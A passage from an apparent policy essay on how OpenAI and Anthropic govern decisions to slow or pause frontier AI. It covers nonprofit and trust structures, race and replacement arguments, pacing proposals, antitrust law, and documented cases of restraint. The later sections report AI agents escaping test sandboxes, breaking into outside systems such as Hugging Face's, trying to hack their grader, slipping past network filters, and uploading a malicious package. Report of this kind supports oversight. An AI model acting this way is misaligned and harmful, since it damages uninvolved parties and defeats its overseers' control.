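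The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

The incentive seems weak for now. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company and a target of $5 trillion. By November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Ignoring newly issued shares, its value would have to grow by about 10.4% a year for the next 14 years to reach the target. A delay that cost 2% of its value would raise that to about 10.6%. The incentive would be stronger near the end of that period. If the shares had risen 9.8 times with a month to go, a short delay could cost the Foundation the whole warrant.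 OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide.

As written, the exclusionary rule also covers this problem, because "any other interest" must include the Foundation's own wealth. But the Foundation would spend that wealth on charity, which a director could easily describe as part of the mission.

### What the attorneys general can do

If the committee approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can act. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is therefore unusual among companies in having a public official who represents everyone it might harm.

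The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can ask to meet members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior managers of the PBC every quarter. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission or control, and must pay for the experts he hires to review such changes. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware doesn't require of other PBCs. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta can take it to court in San Francisco.

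These powers are useful but slow. An attorney general who learns about a bad release at a quarterly meeting can sue, but that won't undo a catastrophe. Neither office is likely to know as much about a new model as the company does. The officials also have reasons to value OpenAI's success. The preamble to California's memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. A regulator considering whether to halt a release would know that the state could lose some of these benefits.

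Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than OpenAI's original proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. In its view, the attorneys general have less to supervise than before, because the nonprofit no longer manages the business directly, but they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. The group particularly regrets that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's AGI technology, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. The group concludes that OpenAI's commercial goals have gone "from means to end".

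### What the courts have left open

In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk, who had helped to fund the OpenAI nonprofit, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claim, which Tabios puts at $150 billion, because he had waited too long to sue. The court therefore never settled whether OpenAI held its assets in trust for a charitable purpose or had broken that trust, so the case did not establish that OpenAI's reorganisation was lawful.

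An ordinary donor would find it hard to raise the question again. Delaware doesn't let donors sue a nonprofit's directors for breach of duty, and usually only another director or the attorney general can. The attorneys general have agreed not to object to the reorganisation, provided OpenAI told them the truth and keeps its promises.

The ordinary PBC duty is even harder to enforce. When Lovely wrote in 2025, no court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its public benefit, and legal scholars couldn't find any case that tried to enforce the duty. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue under it. Members of the public can't, even if the company's conduct harms them.

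At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares. Some of the company's employees probably own that many, so a safety-minded shareholder could bring a case. Winning would be much harder, because the shareholder would have to overcome the business judgment rule and ask a court to order something that might lower the value of their own shares.

The weak duty still protects restraint. Investors who lost money because Anthropic held back a model would face the same rule, and the directors could answer that the law required them to consider the public. But a board that released the model could give much the same answer. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly, but Delaware law leaves the directors to judge whether they have passed it.

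### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI tells people who may have financial interests to ignore them when they decide about safety. Anthropic has instead given the power to elect a majority of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic's lawyers designed for the purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested".

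In October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil Shah, a global health specialist, was the chair, and the other members were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

Anthropic's trustees can't directly stop a release. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and elect or remove directors. If the board decided to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to replace enough directors to reverse the decision, and the company might have released the model by then. The new directors would also have the ordinary PBC duty to consider shareholders'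 returns. Commercial success therefore still counts in Anthropic's decisions even though the trustees have no financial interest, whereas OpenAI's rule is supposed to exclude it.

The main counterweight is a single special share that the seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce that percentage. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

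The board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the founders can fill three. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, if the trust nominates someone for one particular seat of its four, or removes that seat's holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees could decide who holds the fourth.

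The president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by a dominant shareholder. Amodei, a founder, can therefore help send the trust's choice to the employees. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

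Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift to AI companies, discussed the new structure in Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including how to make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. An alliance of founders and employees is an obvious danger to such a commitment, because both groups own shares and would lose money from a long delay. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff and the chief executive together defeated a board that had full legal authority over them. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, so a similar alliance there might not need the threat of mass resignation that OpenAI's staff used.

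The employees could also use their vote to protect the mission. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they know far more about its models than the trustees do. If the trustees became careless, or wanted to appoint a director who cared mainly about the share price, a staff vote would be a sensible safeguard. How employees would vote is hard to predict, and it could change as the company hires people who join for other reasons.

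Outsiders can't say exactly how someone could abolish the trust, because the agreement that governs it isn't public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the certificate in force before the listing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. The author presumes that the unpublished agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the trust's protection against shareholders depends on the size of that majority, which isn't public.

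Enforcement has the same bias. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might well sue trustees who harmed the company but would have little reason to sue trustees who let it pursue a profitable and unsafe strategy.

The trust will matter more once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker can recognise a badly run board but may not be able to tell whether a model is safe to release. The trustees would have to rely on experts for that, and the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

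## Does strategic importance strengthen the case for carrying on?

Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic may lawfully hold back a profitable model. Anyone who wants them to release it therefore has to show that a delay would harm people other than shareholders. Defenders of carrying on make three separate claims about such harm:

- Replacement: a less careful company would do the work instead.
- Rival state: an unfriendly government, in practice China's, would gain.
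- Dependence: customers and public bodies rely on the company's services.

The claim that rivals would quickly take over any work Anthropic stopped doing conflicts with the claim that its customers depend on it, because those customers could switch to the rivals. Both claims can be partly true, since a hospital may need months to change suppliers, but they can't both be fully true of the same product.

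### Dependence on services that already exist

Anthropic (2026) announced that KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, is building Claude into its core business and making it available to more than 276,000 employees. A firm of that size can't return to its old methods in a week. A hospital or benefits office that relied on a model as heavily might hurt people if it tried to.

That is a strong reason to keep existing services running, but a much weaker reason to train a stronger model, because customers can keep using the old model if the new one is postponed. Similarly, an electricity company's duty to maintain supply doesn't require it to open an untested reactor early.

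Computer security is a partial exception, because what defenders need depends on what attackers have. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If criminals get a stronger model, a bank that keeps the same defences will be less safe. That could justify training a stronger model and giving it to defenders, but it wouldn't obviously justify selling the model to everyone, including attackers.

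A company that expects to slow down one day can reduce the harm this would cause in advance, for example by promising to keep older models available and making it easy for customers to switch. If it does the opposite, it is partly responsible for the dependence it later gives as a reason not to stop.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People used the replacement argument long before AI. A scientist who takes a job developing weapons may say that the laboratory would have hired somebody else. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975). The excuse has some force if actions should be judged by their results, because refusing saves nobody when the weapon will be built anyway.

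Some replies deny that only results matter. Glover discusses a principle he names after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take it. Williams thought that adding up the results misses the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. The difficulty with both replies is that if George refuses, he avoids taking part but the weapons get worse, and the people who might die from them could reasonably ask him to take the job.

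Other replies accept that results matter but dispute the facts. A replacement may be slower or less able, or there may be no replacement. A well-known researcher who refuses may also persuade others to refuse. Even if a replacement would do exactly the same work, it follows only that refusing is useless, which isn't a reason to accept.

Glover also attacked the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. An AI company that adds a twentieth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe can't excuse itself by saying that nobody would notice so small a change.

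AI companies use a stronger version of the excuse, closer to George's case, in which whoever replaced them would be worse. Under the earlier model of OpenAI's collapse, giving up work lowers the total risk if mk < 1, where m is the share of the work that others take over and k is how many times as risky that work is when they do it. If the others are equally careful, k is 1, so holding back can't raise the risk, though it may not lower it. If the others would do only half of the work, carrying on is safer only if they are more than twice as dangerous.

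For a short delay, m is probably small. The other leading companies are already training models about as fast as their chips and staff allow, so they couldn't suddenly take on Anthropic's training too. Over a year or two, they could win its customers, hire its researchers and rent the computing power it no longer needed, so m would rise. The replacement argument is therefore stronger against a long unilateral stop than against a two-month one.

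### How a race makes careful teams less careful

The replacement argument treats each company's level of care as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models how competition affects it:

1. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 to 1.
2. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
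3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it isn't safe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.
4. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will overtake if

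s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore afford a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a gap of 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. The exact percentages mean little because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Both teams in the model want a safe outcome, but they reach a dangerous one because the gap between them is small and each dislikes losing.

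In the model, the argument from strategic importance can also increase the danger. If a company persuades its staff and its government that a rival's victory would be terrible, e goes up. If e rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the gap stays at 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The higher e is accurate if the rival really is terrible, but exaggerating how bad the rival is lowers safety just as much.

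Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that an AI race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know more about who is ahead. Two companies may both be more cautious if they don't know how close they are to each other. This is a reason for outside inspectors to report on a company's safety precautions without revealing its capabilities to rivals.

A defender of Anthropic can find support in the model too. A larger lead allows the leader to be more careful, so it can be sensible to want one. But this improves safety only if the leader uses the lead to take more care, and a real company might prefer to use it to win more customers. The model also leaves out binding agreements and laws, which could let both teams choose full safety without either losing its place.

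### Every competitor can give the same excuse

Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each leading company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. At most one can be the most careful. Each also has the same kind of misleading evidence, because its leaders see their own precautions from the inside and their rivals' mistakes in the news.

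The excuse could still be true of a particular company. That company would have to show that it is safer than its careless rival, by a margin that outsiders can check and that is large enough to make mk greater than 1. It would also have to show that its presence takes work away from the rival, because if it only makes the rival hurry, it adds its own risk to the rival's.

It matters which rival would benefit if Anthropic stopped. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for safety and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Anthropic can plausibly say that it would be bad for xAI to take its place. But if most of Anthropic's customers would move to OpenAI, k may be close to 1, and the replacement argument gives Anthropic little reason to go on. The difference in safety also has to last. If a company loosens its precautions to keep up with a careless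 rival, it gradually loses the only advantage that made its presence worthwhile.

If no company can show such a difference, the excuse leads all of them to carry on, which none of them claims to want. It then supports an agreement to slow down together. A company that is racing only because the others are has no reason to refuse such an agreement, as long as it can check that the others keep to it.

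### What would a rival state gain?

An American developer answers, however imperfectly, to courts, elected officials and a free press. If advanced AI brings military power, it seems better for a country with those checks to have it. This argument about China doesn't depend on a company's opinion of itself. In Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected on similar grounds to a regulator for AI. He warned that developers would queue for approval of their models and that the rules would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt them.

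In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The last question is the hardest to answer. A country gains from winning the race only if its AI does what the country wants, so rushing can leave it worse off even if it comes first.

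Amodei accepts a version of the China argument, but uses it to limit how far companies should slow down. In his September essay, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that democracies can slow down only as far as their companies' lead over authoritarian states allows, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow down more.

Suppose American companies lead by L months and slow to a fraction f of their normal speed, while Chinese companies continue at normal speed. The lead runs out after L/(1 − f) months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts twelve months, in which the Americans do six months' work and gain six months for safety. At any reduced speed, the most time they can gain before the lead runs out is L months. The limit may be higher in practice, since followers copy leaders and a slower leader gives them less to copy.

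Amodei hopes slowing down will provide an extra year or two for alignment research. American companies would need a lead about that long to get the extra time without China's cooperation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

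Amodei and Lifland therefore agree that an American company shouldn't simply let China win. America's lead over China is a reason not to stop for ever, but it also leaves time for some delay, so people are wrong to cite it as a reason to refuse any delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, before and after February 2026

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer includes that unilateral promise.

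Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change with the replacement argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

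In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic gave more practical reasons. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results couldn't show that the risk was low, but they weren't enough to show that it was high. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as "currently not possible".

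That last reason is a strange one for dropping a promise to pause. The promise was meant for the case in which adequate safeguards were out of reach, so learning that they might be makes the promise more relevant. Anthropic must also argue that pausing unilaterally would do no good, which depends on the replacement argument.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has adopted some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the same standards. It also promises to report publicly every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks.

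Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That reaction does harm even if Anthropic's reasoning was sound, because a joint slowdown depends on companies believing one another, and a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to persuade rivals to rely on the next.

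In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. A credible joint pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, a way to check that they had stopped, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

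Anyone who sincerely believes the replacement argument should hold this position. But "we expect that we would" is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic has not said which test result would make it ask its rivals to stop. If it did, outsiders could tell whether Anthropic or its rivals were holding up a pause.

### The pacing plan and its critics

Amodei set out a fuller plan on September 12. Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and agents built by OpenAI had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

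1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

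Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't oblige it to train its next model more slowly while it waits for others.

The plan quickly gained support. Within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. This support considerably weakens the replacement argument, because it is hard to insist that rivals would never slow down when the heads of the three most important ones have just said publicly that everyone should.

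Agreeing with an essay does not commit anyone to act on it, however. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and that neither Washington nor Beijing joined in.

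In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks the whole plan favours Anthropic. He doubts that the evaluators would be much of a check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees around them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that evaluators on equal pay would depend on people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

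Karpf is right that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February. But Amodei also asked governments to require the same access at other companies, which would supply some of the force that Karpf finds missing. By November Amodei was proposing a federal law and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a White House accord that recommended similar steps and a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

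### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American competition law makes the joint slowdown harder than the unilateral one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause has the same form.

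Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. A society of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from them, but they would still be asking a court to accept the kind of safety defence that the engineers were refused.

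A company's legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself after a worrying test, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to stop together carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead concludes that the same features that make a pause work, which are commitment, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

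On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, in a federal court in California. They want an injunction and triple damages. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman had written that OpenAI needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

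*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The two complaints are consistent if the plaintiffs object to who makes the safety decisions, although customers who fear for their lives should be willing to wait for the next version. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't mind the companies asking the government for regulation.

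Others suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration takes a similar view. Rivals who agree to slow down could use the agreement to protect their profits, which is why Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions attached. Miller, a competition lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the request for an exemption implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

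Competition law forbids agreements, but it doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model. A company that says it can't slow down alone because of its rivals, and can't slow down with them because of the law, should campaign for Congress to require every developer to stop at a specified level of danger. Obeying that requirement would not be a conspiracy, as Felstead notes, and no developer would fall behind its rivals by complying.

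### Strategic importance as a reason for public control

If a whole country depends on a company's work, the country has a strong interest in how the company does it, and the company alone shouldn't decide how much risk to take. People who call a company too important to slow down usually conclude that the government should leave it alone, but its importance is at least as good a reason for oversight. Governments already supervise large banks more closely because so many people would suffer if one failed.

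In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei draws much the same conclusion. He writes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, proved that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He proposes that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models, and that the government have the power to block a release on specific grounds such as biological weapons or loss of control. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration. Because aeroplanes are essential to the economy, manufacturers are not allowed to decide alone whether a new one is safe to fly.

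In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The companies' strategic importance evidently didn't protect them from restraint.

Public control needn't mean more restraint, though. A government that sees AI as a contest with China may press a company to go faster, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that officials can object to a company's limits as well as its products. Amodei's proposal tries to guard against misuse by confining the power to block models to named risks and adding protections against political favouritism. Those limits would stop officials from blocking a model because they disliked its maker, but officials could still allow a dangerous model that they wanted to use themselves.

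## What have AI companies done when safety cost them money?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back for safety, and each said that doing so was expensive. These cases help test what the companies' leaders say about their priorities. But restraint can also be profitable. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model loses money on the recall but protects its reputation, so an owner who cared only about profit might order the same recall. Restraint therefore reveals a company's priorities only if a company that cared only about profit would have acted differently.

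### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

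OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. When it was published on August 18, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, an expense that will continue for as long as the company keeps the monitoring.

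A purely commercial company would probably have paused too. OpenAI's software had just broken into another company's computers, and NPR has since reported that California is suing OpenAI over the incident. One reason for the pause was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, was unusually good at hacking. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards for release. Astra was on the market ten days later. The pause did not visibly drive customers away. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

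The pause may even have hurt OpenAI's reputation, since it amounted to admitting that the company's models were hard to control. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests that summer and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped onto the real internet. It then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Moving the engineers was a commercial sacrifice, though it attracted much less attention than OpenAI's pause.

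OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. The company permanently stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for developers continued as normal.

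OpenAI announced the wider pause on September 25. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, so the full halt lasted between six and eleven days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then barred internet access during training.

On September 28 OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is better evidence of restraint than either pause in training, because customers pay for persistence and a delayed product loses sales at once, whereas a short pause in training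 costs nothing until the next model is late.

The timing complicates the case because OpenAI had a reason to look responsible. It announced the pause a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when politicians were pressing the companies to be more careful. Trump probably didn't need the reassurance, since he had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

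It is hard to say how much money the delay cost. Postponing the flagship could have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue that autumn, but so could falling prices and customers moving to Claude.

All of these decisions came after something had gone wrong or a test had produced a worrying result. On the day of the delay, OpenAI published a proposal for acting earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". The documentation requirement would take up OpenAI's time on every such run, including those that nobody outside the company was worried about. Keeping to it would therefore be stronger evidence of the company's priorities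 than a pause that follows a scandal.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's best-known case of restraint began in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 others that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

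Anthropic gave up the revenue it would have earned by selling its most capable model to everyone. Nobody outside the company knows how much that was, but it was probably less than it first appears. Participants who used up their credits were to pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's best public model at the time. The credits themselves cost Anthropic only the computing power used, which is less than their face value. Anthropic has also been short of computing power, so if it had sold a large, expensive model to everyone in April, it might have had to turn away customers for its other models.

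The restriction was also very good publicity. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell warns the public and impresses investors at the same time, and outsiders can't tell which it cares about more. Axios found that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first. That may be the result of the race to the top, or it may show that staged release is cheap enough for any developer to adopt.

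Limiting who can buy a model also doesn't control what the model does inside a laboratory. Mythos 5 was one of the models in Anthropic's three escapes, according to 北京商报. A partner had isolated the test environment incorrectly, and during the escapes Claude models scanned public internet addresses, got into real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

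### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic took its largest known commercial risk over two limits on military use. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what happened next, drawing on a court's later opinion:

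- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term.
- On February 26 Anthropic refused.
- On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

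Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model on his terms. In his public refusal, Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Strategic importance is usually given as a reason not to restrain an AI company, but here the government argued that Claude was too important for Anthropic to be allowed its own restraints.

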